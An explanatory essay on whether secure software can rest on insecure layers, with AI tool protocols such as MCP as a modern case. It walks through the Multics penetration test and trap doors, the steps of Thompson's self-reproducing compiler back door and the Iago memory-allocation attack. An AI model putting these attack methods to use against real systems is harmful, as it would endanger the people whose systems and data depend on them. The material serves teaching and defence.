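# Whether secure software can be built on systems designed without security

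## Layers, trust and the argument from insecure foundations

Computer security is the engineering of computer systems that keep working as intended when someone attacks them. It is hard partly because no program works alone. A program on an office server relies on an operating system to open files and a network to carry messages, and the operating system relies on a processor and memory chips. Engineers designed many of these parts in the 1970s and 1980s, often for small groups of users who knew one another, and billions of people now depend on them. Security specialists have argued for decades about whether software built on such foundations inherits their weaknesses, however careful its developers are. The argument has become topical again since late 2024, because companies are connecting AI systems to files, databases and online services through new protocols, and some researchers and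 government agencies see similarities to the early internet.

### A clinic and its layers

A layer is a part of a computer system that offers services to the parts above it. For example, a small medical clinic might run an appointment program on an on-site server. The program stores who is coming, when and why, and shows the doctor's notes for returning patients.

The bottom layer is the hardware, which includes a processor, memory, a disk and the firmware that starts them up. The operating system runs on the hardware. It divides memory among programs, keeps the files and stops one program from reading another's data. Its developers wrote most of it in C, a programming language from the early 1970s. The next layer contains the language runtime, which executes the appointment program's code, together with a database and a few dozen libraries that the clinic's developer downloaded and never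 read. The appointment program runs on top of all these layers.

Patients book from home, so the program also needs the internet's protocols, the shared rules by which machines exchange data. The Internet Protocol (IP) moves packets from one address to another. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) puts the packets in order and resends any that went missing, and the Domain Name System (DNS) turns the clinic's web name into an address. The developer had no say in any of these. Each layer hides its workings from the layer above, so one person can write an appointment program in a few weeks with little idea what most of the layers underneath are doing.

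Later the clinic wants patients to be able to reschedule visits by typing requests such as "move my Thursday visit to next week". It opens the program to an AI agent, an AI system that acts by calling tools such as programs, databases and online services. To do this, the developer writes a tool server, a program that offers tools to AI applications. The server uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for finding and calling tools, which the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024.

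The US National Security Agency (NSA) traces the path of such a request in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026). The application passes the user's words to a language model, which interprets them and produces a structured request. A client library turns that request into an MCP message and sends it to the tool server. The server matches the message to one of its tools, the tool runs, and the result returns by the same path. The clinic might have one tool that lists free slots, another that moves a booking, and a third that reads a patient's notes. The NSA mentions queries to electronic health records, like those the third tool would make, as a sensitive task for which people are already adopting MCP.

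### What "secure" can mean

The clinic's server could keep every record secret and still be useless because somebody has flooded it with requests. So engineers begin with security properties, the conditions that must hold under attack. For the clinic, secrecy means that only the patient and the treating staff can read the notes. Integrity means that only authorized people can change a booking or an allergy warning. Availability means that the reception desk can open the day's list.

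Whether a security property holds depends on who is attacking. A threat model specifies which attackers a system should withstand and what they can do. In *Security Engineering*, Anderson sorts attackers into state agencies, criminals who mostly want money, researchers who look for flaws, and people with personal motives, such as bullies and stalkers. Microsoft and Google have to worry about all four groups, but most firms and individuals face only some, and Anderson wants engineers to help each client work out which.

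The clinic probably has to fear extortionists who copy its records and demand payment, and perhaps a patient's former partner who wants to know when that patient will be in the building. A short threat model could assume that the attacker can read and alter anything on the network between a patient and the clinic, and can send the program any message, but cannot get into the back room or bribe the staff.

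A vulnerability is a flaw in the code, design or settings that lets an attacker break one of the system's security properties. A bug that shows another patient's notes to anyone who changes a number in the web address is a vulnerability, while one that prints the wrong date on a reminder is an ordinary bug.

Calling software "secure" means that a stated property holds against a stated attacker. Even people who want much stricter standards do not promise more than that. The White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023) proposed making software companies liable when they fail to take reasonable precautions, but accepted that even the most advanced security programmes cannot prevent every vulnerability. Since no software is perfectly secure, whatever its foundations, the useful question is whether a particular property can hold against a particular attacker when the layers underneath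 have known weaknesses.

### Trusted and trustworthy

In computer security, a part of a system is trusted if security fails when it misbehaves, and trustworthy if there is good reason to think it will not misbehave. Calling a part trusted is closer to a warning than to the praise it would be in everyday speech. The clinic's operating system can read every record on the disk, so the clinic trusts it, even if nobody there has ever thought about it.

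In the draft textbook chapter *Introduction* (2007), Fred Schneider says a trustworthy system must do everything its users expect and nothing else, despite attacks, operator errors and the usual flaws in software. There must also be a compelling basis for believing that it will, which is the harder requirement to meet. A server that behaves well for ten years still falls short if nobody had grounds to predict that it would. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines trustworthiness in terms of the critical requirements for a particular component or system, so trustworthiness is relative, as security is.

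The trusted computing base is all the parts of a system that must behave correctly for a given security property to hold. The NIST glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* includes hardware, firmware and software. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) describes it as a small amount of software and hardware on which security depends, as distinct from a much larger amount that can misbehave without affecting security. The paper then qualifies this slightly. A failure outside the trusted computing base may cause the system to refuse access it should have granted, but must never cause it to grant access it should have refused. The paper calls this "fail-secure". Designers hope to keep the trusted computing base small, but many real systems have a very large one.

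People can easily leave things out when they list the parts of a trusted computing base. Rushby (1984) shows why in *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems*, using an imaginary bureaucracy. Untrusted clerks handle folders at several levels of secrecy. Each level has its own office and vault, and a guard in the central hallway checks which vault a clerk may enter and what the clerk is carrying. If a door connected two of the offices, a clerk with no clearance could walk through it and copy secret papers without meeting the guard, so the walls belong to the trusted computing base too. Rushby takes three requirements for the guard from the US Defense Department's evaluation criteria: nobody can tamper with the guard, nobody can bypass the guard, and the guard's job is small enough to test completely. The first two depend mainly on the building.

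The building can also leak secrets through requests for unclassified folders. Suppose the unclassified vault holds 26 folders of different sizes, and a filing clerk fetches them and records where each one is. A clerk from the secret office asks for the 5th smallest, then the 14th, the 9th, the 7th, the 13th and the 1st. Read as letters of the alphabet, the requests spell ENIGMA, and the filing clerk can write that down for the next unclassified visitor. The word gets out without any secret paper passing the guard, so security depends on the filing clerk, even though the job appeared to have nothing to do with it.

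With that warning in mind, the trusted computing base for the secrecy of the clinic's patient records, against the attacker described above, contains at least:

- the server's processor, memory and firmware;
- the operating system, and above all its kernel, the core that can read any program's memory;
- the language runtime, the database, and every library that runs inside the program, because each of them can reach the records;
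- the appointment program's own code for authentication (establishing who is making a request) and authorization (deciding what that party may do);
- the software that encrypts traffic, the keys it uses, and the organisations that issue the certificates by which a patient's browser recognises the clinic;
- the computers and browsers on which staff open the records, and each patient's own phone, though only for that patient's records.

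The routers and cables between the clinic and its patients are not on the list, because the program encrypts what it sends over them. Lampson and colleagues similarly point out that anyone can fetch a digitally signed message from a place they do not trust and still be confident about who signed it. A list for availability would include the routers, because a router that drops every packet shuts down the booking page without revealing any secrets.

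Connecting the agent makes the list longer, so more parties can expose the patients' notes. The list now includes the tool server and the AI application with its client library. It also includes the model, to the extent that the model chooses which record to fetch and where to send the contents. If the notes pass through the machines of the company that runs the model, those machines are on the list too.

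### The argument

The argument from insecure foundations has five premises, with an intermediate conclusion after the fourth.

1. The designers of widely used languages, operating systems and protocols did not make security an aim.
2. Software cannot be more secure than the layers it must trust.
3. Nobody can replace those layers at a price that anyone will pay.
4. Protection that people add later does not make good what the design left out.

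So new software inherits the insecurity of the layers beneath it.

5. AI tool ecosystems stand on these layers, and their developers are building them in the same way, so they will fare the same.

Premise 1 is a historical claim that people usually illustrate with the internet. Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026) recount in *From TCP/IP to MCP* that the internet grew out of a small, closed network of mostly academic users in the 1970s, when access from home seemed implausible, and that security was not a priority. The premise doesn't imply that the designers were careless, because they built for the users they had, and very different users came later.

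Premise 2 nearly follows from the definition of "trusted". If the operating system can read every patient's notes, then an attacker who takes over the operating system can read them too, however carefully the appointment program is written. Loscocco, Smalley and colleagues (1998) made this point in *The Inevitability of Failure* when arguing for secure operating systems. The premise covers only the layers that software *must trust*, not every layer it uses. For example, the clinic's program uses the routers but does not have to trust them with its secrets.

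Premise 3 concerns money and coordination. The clinic cannot replace TCP/IP with something safer, because its patients' phones would not support the replacement. Bucknall and colleagues attribute this to network effects. A protocol becomes more useful as more people adopt it, so a new, safer one offers little to its first users. Governments seem to accept this in practice. The White House called many of the internet's technical foundations inherently vulnerable, yet it proposed a "clean-up" that would not disrupt the services running on them.

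Premise 4 comes in two versions. Rushby holds the stricter one, that repairing flaws as they are found cannot produce a truly secure system. Many of the flaws reflect inadequacies in the basic design, and complete repair is infeasible. There is also no way to demonstrate that the last flaw is gone from a system whose designers never had that aim. Attacking a system can show that it has flaws but not that it has none. Rushby concludes that designers have to build security in from the start.

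Bucknall and colleagues defend the milder version, in which a retrofit (a security measure added to a system already in use) can work well technically but arrives late and at great expense. It has to be installed without interrupting service and remain compatible with older equipment, which can give attackers a way in. Each organisation may also gain very little from adopting the measure until most others have. Under this version, the clinic's foundations stay weak until someone pays to fix them, which could take decades, whereas under the strict version they stay weak for good.

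If all four premises hold, neither replacing nor repairing the foundation is an option, and the clinic's developer inherits the weaknesses of every layer the program has to trust. The White House goes a little further, holding that everything new that people build on this foundation also adds vulnerabilities of its own.

Premise 5 contains two claims about AI tools. The modest claim is that a tool server runs on the same operating systems and networks as everything else, so whatever is true of the appointment program is true of the tool server. The more ambitious claim is that protocols such as MCP are becoming a foundation too, and that their developers are repeating the earlier mistake. The NSA likens MCP to early web protocols because its designers released it in a flexible, underspecified form and its adoption then outpaced the development of its security model. Bucknall and colleagues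 cite a count of more than 70,000 potential MCP servers about 15 months after launch, and note that the internet took roughly two decades to reach a comparable number of hosts. If a protocol becomes harder to change as it gains users, MCP is becoming harder to change much faster than the internet's protocols did.

"Will fare the same" is the strongest wording of premise 5. Bucknall and colleagues, who have compared the internet and agent protocols at greatest length, do not go that far. They call the analogy imperfect because the internet came out of decades of publicly funded research, while companies developed the agent protocols in months. They also say they have not established that MCP currently has a security deficit, only that the conditions for one are present.

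## What "designed without security" means, and how far it is true

Premise 1, that the designers did not make security an aim, mostly fits what they delivered. TCP/IP does not check who sent a packet, and C does not stop a program from writing past the end of its own data. The premise is weaker as an explanation of why the systems lack these protections, because people use "designed without security" for four different histories, and in the best-known cases somebody did think about attackers.

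### Four histories behind one phrase

The clinic's appointment program could end up insecure in any of these ways:

- The developer never considers security. Each patient's page has a number in its web address, and it doesn't occur to the developer that a visitor might type in a different number.
- The developer considers a different attacker. Burglars are the worry, so the server sits in a locked room. Years later the clinic connects it to the internet.
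- The developer considers security and leaves it out, because of cost, speed or a rule about secrecy. For example, the developer would like to encrypt the records on the disk, but the old server is too slow.
- The developer leaves security to whoever installs the program. Other clinics buy it with a note telling them to put a login page in front of it, and some never do. The launch of MCP without authorization raised a similar problem.

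The reason a design lacks security affects how it can be repaired. If protection was left out because servers were too slow or a cipher was classified, developers can add it once that changes, provided the design has room for it. If security was left to the installer, the design may not need to change, but every installer has to do the work. If the design relied on a locked room, the room is still useful after the server goes online, but it doesn't stop attackers who connect over the network. The hardest case is a design whose designers never thought about attackers, because it may have no suitable place for a defence. Rushby's strict version of premise 4 is about systems like that.

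### The internet

The best evidence for premise 1 comes from Clark (1988), in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols*. David Clark, an MIT computer scientist, had chaired an early board that guided the protocols' development for DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Clark ranked the designers' goals in order of importance:

1. Communication continues when networks or gateways (the machines that join networks together) fail.
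2. The internet supports several types of communications service.
3. It works over many kinds of network.
4. Its resources can be under distributed management.
5. It is cost effective.
6. Attaching a new computer takes little effort.
7. Someone can account for the resources used.

Clark wrote that a different order of priorities would have produced an entirely different network. The military needed communications that would survive a war, and detailed accounting matters less in wartime, so survival came first and accounting last. Designers of a commercial network would have reversed that order.

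The word "security" does not appear in the list. When Clark republished the paper with a commentary in 2013, he found the omission "somewhat odd" and had trouble reconstructing what the designers had been thinking. He had already put security at the top of the requirements he drew up for a future internet in about 2008.

The goal of surviving failures is a little like security, since it concerns availability. Clark accepted in 2013 that it could count as a special case of security, but pointed out that the original discussion contains no hint that someone might cause the failures on purpose. The 1988 paper does give a "hostile environment" as the reason for putting survival first, but this seems to mean an army that destroys equipment rather than a user who sends harmful packets.

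Clark later said more directly of untrustworthy users, "we thought we could exclude them." Bibliobytes' *Internet of Crime?* (2015) quotes the remark from a 2015 *Washington Post* article. By that account, the designers did have a threat model, which assumed that attackers would stay outside.

This was a reasonable assumption about the ARPANET, the military-funded research network that came before the internet. It had 15 nodes in 1971 and 37 in 1973, and few institutions could qualify to join. In Xconomy's *What ARPANET's History Can Teach Us About Cybersecurity*, David Walden, who helped build its packet switches, recalls that a site would have fired anyone who misbehaved. His colleague Alex McKenzie told Xconomy that they thought they were building a prototype, and that someone would surely build another later and learn from their mistakes.

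At least one security proposal was raised at a seminar on operating systems at the University of Colorado in January 1972. The computer scientist Peter Denning wanted to know who was trying to log in to his computers remotely, since the network delivered only packets. Denning told Xconomy that most people in the room opposed "caller ID", and that the argument for a right to anonymity won. This is one participant's memory, decades later, of a meeting held more than a year before the first draft of TCP. The seminar did not decide the internet's design, but people were discussing whether to identify senders before that design existed.

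TCP/IP still does not authenticate senders, and Kostyuk and Landau note that this makes various attacks possible. Denning thinks many of today's attacks would fail if the network identified the people behind them. That may be optimistic, because an intruder who takes over someone else's computer can also use its identity.

Around 1973, Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), the firm that had built the ARPANET's switches, developed an encryption device called the Private Line Interface with DARPA's sponsorship. Yost explains in *Computer Security, Part 2* that the device sat between a host computer and the switch that connected it to the network. It could therefore encrypt messages before they reached the first switch, without any change to the switches. The historian Bradley Fidler told Xconomy that an encryption system was in operation by 1976.

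DuPont and Fidler, in *Edge Cryptography and the Codevelopment of Computer Networks and Cybersecurity* (2017), use this device to argue that networks and cryptography developed together. In a passage quoted by the newsletter Keyed In, they suggest that the usual story misses this because historians of computer networks and historians of cryptography tended to neglect each other's subject. According to Yost, they show that the device set a pattern of placing cryptographic tools at a network's edge, which the internet inherited. Keyed In itself holds that the ARPANET's threat model left out eavesdropping. That may be true of the universities, but their sponsor was paying for a device to protect against eavesdroppers at the time.

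Little of this work reached the civilian internet, which Fidler (2017), in *Cybersecurity governance*, attributes to an administrative decision. The Defense Department managed research on networks separately from research on network security, and restricted the security research to military networks. Fidler concludes that the early internet's lack of security technology was "not an oversight, but a necessary compromise". In 1983 the military, worried by how large the ARPANET had grown, moved its own nodes to a separate network called MILNET, and it kept other networks for classified traffic.

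Vint Cerf designed TCP with Bob Kahn. Slashdot's *TCP/IP Might Have Been Secure From the Start* quotes him as saying that in the mid-1970s, while at Stanford, he also worked on a classified NSA project to build a secure internet and could not share its cryptography with colleagues. Leyden (2014), in *Vint Cerf wanted to make internet secure from the start*, adds that engineers had wanted an encryption layer in the original specifications. The public alternative was public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secrets without first agreeing on a key. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had published the idea, but the RSA algorithm that made it practical appeared only in 1977.

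Secrecy was probably one reason among several. In an earlier account, Cerf (1993) confirms that security specialists became more involved in the TCP work around 1975, three years before the last major revision. But when he describes his ambitions for the project there, he mentions flexible military communication across different kinds of network and does not mention built-in encryption. Secrecy also cannot explain why the network does not identify senders, since people in 1972 objected on principle to identifying them.

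The historian Janet Abbate told Xconomy that the internet's designers let people attach whatever they liked at the ends and had the network move the packets. That left protection to the people who wrote the applications. Kostyuk and Landau note that people who call the internet insecure are often talking about those applications rather than the network.

So for the internet, "the designers never considered security" is the least accurate of the four descriptions. Fidler calls the usual story of a small, trusting community "not wrong" but incomplete, which seems about right.

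### Programming languages

It is harder to argue that the protection was unavailable for programming languages. In the Turing Award lecture *The Emperor's Old Clothes*, Hoare (1980) recalled designing a version of the language ALGOL 60 for a small British computer manufacturer in the early 1960s. "The first principle was security," Hoare said, but used the word in a different sense, to mean that every program should produce either a result or an error message that its programmer could understand, and that no program should make the computer "run wild".

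One consequence was the bounds check. An array is a numbered row of storage places, such as the clinic's 20 appointment slots for a day. If a faulty program tries to use slot 25, a system with bounds checks stops and reports an error. Without the check, the program reads or overwrites whatever is in memory beyond the array, and an attacker who controls what it writes may be able to take over the program. Hoare's system checked every use of every array while the program ran.

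Years later the company asked its customers whether they wanted an option to turn the checks off to make their programs run faster. They unanimously said no, because they knew how often such errors occurred in real use. In 1980 Hoare noted "with fear and horror" that language designers and users still had not learned this. He added that in any respectable branch of engineering, leaving out such precautions would long have been illegal.

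These customers' computers had very little memory. A program that was one word too long could not run at all, so Hoare's second principle was to keep programs compact. If bounds checks were practical on those machines, it is hard to see why they would not be on later ones, though an operating system may need more speed than the programs Hoare's customers ran. The customers did not always choose safety. They also wanted to drop the rule that programmers must declare every variable before using it, which catches many misspelled names. In 1963 Hoare passed the request to the committee in charge of ALGOL, which refused it.

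C's designers left array bounds checks to the programmer, and C compilers do not normally add them. In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) compare C with PL/I, an older language whose text strings have a stated maximum length. If a PL/I programmer copies a string into a space that is too small, the compiled program cuts it short. A C string runs until the first zero byte, and the language does not ensure that it fits where the programmer puts it. Karger and Schell conclude that programmers have to work very hard to avoid writing past the end of a string in C, whereas in PL/I they would have to work very hard to do so.

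C therefore belongs with the designs that leave protection out for efficiency and make it the implementer's responsibility. Its designers had alternatives to look at. Hoare's checks also stopped a kind of attack he had not considered, so a designer can provide a good deal of security without thinking about attackers.

### Multics, a system designed for security

Systems that were designed with security as an aim help test whether premise 1 explains today's insecurity. Multics is the best-documented early example. MIT and its partners conceived it in 1965 as a "computer utility", a large machine that many customers would share. Karger and Schell point out that these customers might have conflicting interests, so the operating system had to protect them from one another.

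The published history of Multics security problems contains essentially no buffer overflows, the type of error that bounds checks prevent. Karger and Schell give part of the credit to PL/I, the language the developers chose for the system over an ancestor of C. The hardware could also prevent data from being run as a program, which defeats most attacks of this kind. Memory was divided into segments, and running off the end of one usually caused an error instead of reaching the next. The stack, where a program keeps track of unfinished tasks, grew in a direction that made an overflow overwrite unused space instead of the address the program would return to.

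The privileged core of Multics was also small by later standards, at about 628 kilobytes in 1973. The security module of the NSA's Security-Enhanced Linux and its example policy were together more than two and a half times that size in 2002, not counting Linux itself.

The US Air Force still doubted that all this was enough. It wanted a machine in the Pentagon that people with Secret and Top Secret clearances could use at the same time, and it proposed a joint project with Honeywell, the manufacturer, to improve Multics. Honeywell at first declined, saying the system was already secure enough, so the Air Force set out to collect evidence. Paul Karger and Roger Schell, two officers who had worked on Multics as students at MIT, tried to break in. They published their evaluation in 1974.

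The Air Force bought computer time at MIT and at Honeywell's site in Phoenix, as any customer could, and the two officers attacked these machines without privileged accounts. They could read the system's source code, as could every user at MIT. They perfected their attacks on a duplicate Multics machine before running them against MIT's. They obtained and decrypted password files, and hid what they had done by changing the record of when files were last modified, which was more or less the only audit trail Multics had.

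Karger and Schell's most important attack was on the product itself. On MIT's development machine, they planted a trap door, a hidden way past the protection, in one of the system's own routines. Honeywell then distributed it, and the two confirmed that it had reached the Pentagon. The trap door was harmless, but changing a single instruction would have made it dangerous. Although they hinted in their report that it existed, nobody found it until about a year after publication, when it caused an odd error during a security audit at General Motors. Another of their trap doors opened only with a password, so ordinary testing was very unlikely to reveal it.

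In their 1974 report, Karger and Schell judged the design principles of Multics significantly better than those of other systems of the time. They thought Multics was good enough for a closed installation where every user had at least a Secret clearance, but not for one open to people without clearances. For an open installation, they recommended rebuilding it around a security kernel, because patches and add-ons would not be enough. A security kernel is a core that checks every access to data and is small enough for someone to prove correct. It does the job of the guard in Rushby's imaginary bureaucracy.

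One way to read this result is that Multics, too, had the wrong attacker in its threat model. Its designers wanted to protect customers from one another, while Karger and Schell acted like professional spies who corrupt a product before the customer receives it. Designing Multics for security made it much easier to improve, though it did not make it secure. The Air Force and Honeywell later added mandatory access controls, which set who may read what and cannot be overridden by individual users. Karger and Schell say the original design greatly helped. Similar additions were awkward on other operating systems because those systems had not been structured for security. In 1985 the improved Multics earned class B2 in the Defense Department's evaluation scheme, two steps below the top class, A1.

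Multics never got its security kernel. Honeywell, MIT, the Air Force and the research organisation MITRE started work on one, but in August 1976 the Air Force command responsible ordered an end to all of the service's computer security work. According to Karger and Schell, the project had been successful and inexpensive, and users in the Army, Navy and Air Force wanted it. Other teams later built kernels intended for class A1, for VAX computers and for the x86 processors common in personal computers. Karger and Schell cite these kernels as proof that their recommendation was practical, but they are not neutral, since Karger worked on the VAX kernel and Schell on the x86 one.

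### Did the market reject security?

Multics had few direct successors in the market. Shapiro (2004), in *Extracting the Lessons of Multics*, argues that the reasons were mostly economic and had little to do with whether buyers wanted security. The US government awarded the Multics contract in 1964, but the commercial version appeared only in 1973, when it was "arguably the perfect answer to the problems of 1964". By then, departments within organisations were buying their own small, cheap computers, and Multics was an expensive central one.

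Multics also could not move to the cheaper machines, because it relied on segmented memory and protection rings (nested privilege levels), and the makers of the most successful computers dropped both. Shapiro adds that neither feature was necessary. Later systems, including the x86 kernel, KeyKOS and Shapiro's own research project, EROS, showed that two privilege levels and ordinary memory management are enough.

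This view differs in emphasis from that of Karger and Schell, who admire the segments for catching overflows. The two views are compatible if segments were one of several good ways to protect memory. In that case, Multics was expensive partly because of how its designers made it secure, and its failure is little evidence of what security has to cost.

According to Shapiro, buyers chose cheap local computers over an expensive shared one, and gave up the shared computer's protection without really deciding to. Neither UNIX nor Windows kept the foundations of Multics security or successfully replaced them. Karger and Schell attribute the loss partly to developers, who mistakenly thought that security mattered less on small or single-user computers, which the internet then connected to strangers. Shapiro also points to the cheap processors of the time, which could not support even basic protection.

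Economics of this kind does not explain everything, however. Honeywell turned down the first proposal for improvements because it was satisfied with what it had, and the Air Force stopped the work on the kernel even though it had better reasons than most customers to want secure computers.

Karger and Schell write that in 2002 most vendors still claimed the market would not pay for a high assurance of security, while customers said nobody had ever offered them that choice in a mainstream product. Multics had avoided part of this problem because Honeywell shipped the new access controls to every customer in the standard product, so application developers had to make their programs work with them. On other systems the equivalent protections were optional, and many application developers did not know they existed.

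## How an insecure lower layer can defeat the software above it

Application developers who get little protection from an operating system can try to build it into their own programs. In 1998, Loscocco and five other NSA researchers argued that this cannot work, because the operating system has to protect whatever security code runs on top of it. They wrote that any effort that ignores this can only produce a "fortress built upon sand", a phrase they took from a 1996 paper by D. Baker. Their argument is the best case for premise 2, that software cannot be more secure than the layers it must trust.

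### Deciding and enforcing

Their main example is access control, which they split into a decider and an enforcer. Suppose a receptionist at the clinic requests a patient's notes through the appointment program. The enforcer is the code that fetches the notes and either shows or withholds them. It first calls the decider, which looks up the receptionist's role in a staff table, applies the clinic's rules and returns yes or no.

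Now suppose someone opens an infected attachment on the server, so that a malicious program is running beside the appointment program. It could get at the notes in several ways:

- Tampering: it edits the staff table so that the receptionist counts as a doctor, or it changes the decider's code on the disk.
- Bypassing: it opens the database file directly, and the enforcer never runs.
- Spoofing: if the decider is a separate program, the malicious program takes its place and answers yes to everything. It could also show a doctor a fake login window and collect the password.

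The appointment program cannot prevent any of this alone. Its developer could add a checksum to reveal changes to the staff table, but the malicious program can also change the files that hold the checksum and the code that verifies it. Any further check has the same problem unless it relies on something the malicious program cannot alter. On an ordinary computer, that has to be the operating system or something below it.

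Loscocco and colleagues wanted operating systems to provide two features. The first was mandatory security, meaning rules that users cannot override, as in the improved Multics. Under the more usual discretionary controls, a program gets all the permissions of the user who runs it and can often change them too, so an attachment that a doctor opens can do whatever the doctor can. The second was a trusted path, a way for users to reach the genuine software that no other program can imitate, along with an equivalent for communication between programs. Windows NT had a trusted path for logging in and changing passwords, but other applications could not use it. Windows NT also let a server identify the client calling it, but gave the client no way to identify the server.

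Encryption does not remove the need for these features. The paper describes a hypothetical hardware token that encrypts perfectly and never reveals its keys. Malicious software could still stop a program from calling the token or, once the user had activated it, use it to sign or decrypt data as the user. SSL, which encrypts web traffic, has a similar limit, because an attacker inside either computer can read the data before encryption or after decryption.

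The paper relies on reasoning and published examples, so it does not show how often attackers use these routes. It claims only that a secure operating system is necessary. It accepts that applications also need their own security, and that security features are not enough without assurance, meaning evidence that they work as intended.

### What a guarantee depends on

Suppose the clinic's developer proves that the appointment program shows notes only to the treating staff. The proof has to make assumptions about the layers below, for example that the operating system keeps other programs out of the appointment program's memory and that the database returns the record requested. If A stands for all these assumptions together and P for the security property, the developer has proved "if A, then P".

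If A is false, the proof does not show whether P is true. P may still be true, because the notes may stay secret if no attacker notices the problem. But attackers look for ways to make A false, so the clinic should not count on that. Premise 2 is therefore most accurate if it means that a guarantee for the upper software holds only if its assumptions about the lower layers hold. Flaws in the lower layers that do not affect those assumptions do not affect the guarantee.

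Confidence in A falls quickly as the number of layers grows. If a property needs n layers to be sound, and each is sound with probability p independently of the others, the probability that all of them are sound is pⁿ. Suppose, for illustration, that the clinic is 95% confident in each of seven main layers. Its confidence in all seven is 0.95⁷, or about 70%. If the program also uses 40 libraries and the clinic is 99% confident in each, its confidence in all the libraries is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. Its confidence that every layer and library is sound is the product of the two, or about 47%.

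The 47% figure assumes that the parts are sound or flawed independently of each other. Without that assumption, the chance that everything is sound could be anywhere from 25% to 95%. It cannot exceed the chance for the weakest part, which is 95%, or fall below 100% minus all the separate doubts, which add up to 75 percentage points. Layers made by the same company or written in the same language probably tend to be sound or fail together. This would make the true figure higher than 47%, but it would also make one layer a poor backup for another.

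The multiplication also leaves out the attacker, who can choose where to look and often needs only one success.

### A back door in the compiler

A compiler turns source code, which people can read, into an executable file, which the machine runs and hardly anyone reads. The same compiler may have produced many of a computer's layers, so if it is corrupt, they can all fail together. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described how to corrupt one without leaving a trace in any source code. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of UNIX, did it like this:

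1. He changed the source code of the C compiler so that, whenever it compiled the UNIX login program, it added a back door: a password of his choosing that would open any account. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this.
2. He added code that recognised when the compiler was compiling a new version of itself, and inserted both changes into the new version. This code had to be able to reproduce its own text.
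3. He compiled the altered source, installed the result as the official compiler, and deleted both changes from the source.

After that, the source code of the compiler and the login program was clean, but every new compiler still contained the back door and passed it on.

Even a harmless compiler's executable can contain information that is missing from its source code. C programmers write `\v` for the vertical tab, a character whose code is 11. To add support for `\v` to a compiler, someone has to write 11 in its source once. After that version is compiled, the source can define `\v` simply as `\v`, because the executable already contains the number. Thompson's back door persists in the executable in the same way after it is removed from the source.

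In "Reflections on Trusting Trust", Ken Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." His example was a compiler altered to insert a backdoor, but he said an attacker could also alter an assembler or a processor's microcode, and that the lower the layer, the harder the change is to detect. He had found the idea in Karger and Schell's Air Force critique of Multics.

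In *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler* (2023), Russ Cox describes obtaining the code for Thompson's back-doored compiler from him and running it on a simulated 1970s UNIX machine. The code, which Thompson had finished by June 1975, has 99 lines, plus a 20-line script. Thompson once let another group at Bell Labs take a copy of the compiler. They noticed that it grew slightly each time it compiled itself, and they eventually broke the part that reproduced the back door, but Thompson says they never worked out what it was. The growth came from a bug in his code, so a more careful attacker might have escaped notice.

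Thompson's conclusion is too strong, however, because there is a way to check a compiler without writing a new one. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* explains the method, which develops an idea of Henry Spencer's. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler is supposed to have compiled itself from known source code. The person checking it first compiles that source with an unrelated second compiler. The resulting executable will look different from the suspect one, because the two compilers translate differently. But if the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, both executables are translations of the same source and should behave identically.

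The checker then uses the new executable to compile the same source again. The output should match the suspect compiler bit for bit. If it does not, either someone has tampered with something or one of the method's conditions has failed, such as the compiler always producing the same output from the same input. In his 2009 dissertation, Wheeler extended the method to compilers that did not compile themselves and gave a formal proof. He tested it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one he had deliberately corrupted.

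To pass this test, an attacker has to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways, and the defender can choose the second one after the attack. The second compiler may even be malicious, as long as it does nothing that affects this check. The defender still has to assume that the two compilers do not share a back door, but this is a much weaker assumption than that a single compiler has no back door.

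Diverse double-compiling depends on the compilers being different enough. The developers of GNU Mes, a small compiler for building other software from scratch, got identical results on three Linux distributions. But Wheeler points out that they used three versions of GCC and that the distributions shared many components, including the Linux kernel, so he thinks the check added only limited confidence. Even a perfect match shows only that the executable corresponds to its source. Someone still has to read the source, and the hardware could also be corrupt.

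Real attackers have succeeded with simpler methods than Thompson's. In 2015 they persuaded iPhone developers to use a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's programming tools, which added malicious code to the developers' apps. The security company FireEye estimated that this affected more than 4,000 apps.

### An operating system that lies

Another way to protect a program from an untrustworthy lower layer is to put a shield between them. Overshadow, a research system from 2008, did this from underneath the operating system. The operating system could read a protected program's memory only in encrypted form, and any change to that data would be detected. The program still used the operating system to open files, receive messages and obtain memory.

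Two of Overshadow's developers, Ports and Garfinkel, described the gap this left in *Towards Application Security on Untrusted Operating Systems* (2008). One of their examples is a lock, which a program uses to ensure that only one of its tasks changes something at a time. A hostile operating system could grant the lock to two tasks at once. In the clinic, two patients might then book the same slot, even though the program's code was correct and nobody had touched its memory.

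Checkoway and Shacham, in *Iago Attacks*, showed in 2013 that false answers could do much more. They named the attacks after the villain of *Othello*, who ruins people by talking to them. One of their attacks uses memory allocation, and the basic version works as follows:

1. The program asks the operating system for some unused memory to hold incoming data.
2. The operating system replies with an address, which is just a number. Instead of the address of unused memory, it gives the place on the program's own stack that holds the return address.
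3. The program reads the incoming data into what it believes is unused memory, and overwrites the return address.
4. When the task ends, the program continues at a place the attacker has chosen.

The shield does not stop this, because the program itself does the writing, and it is allowed to write to its own memory. With a more elaborate version of the attack, Checkoway and Shacham took over a four-line program that only requested 100 bytes of memory. They also made a small server from the OpenSSL encryption library print its secret key, which the shield was supposed to hide from the operating system.

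Even harmless-looking values that an operating system gives a program can affect security. The Apache web server used each process's identification number to help vary the random values for its encrypted connections. An operating system that repeated an old number and an old time could replay a customer's recorded connection, and perhaps make the same payment twice.

These experiments ran on ordinary Linux with a modified kernel, and the researchers turned off the random placement of memory to make their work easier. They say they did not break Overshadow itself, which might have handled some of these cases. But the attacks rely only on system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system, and Linux's designers never meant programs to distrust the results.

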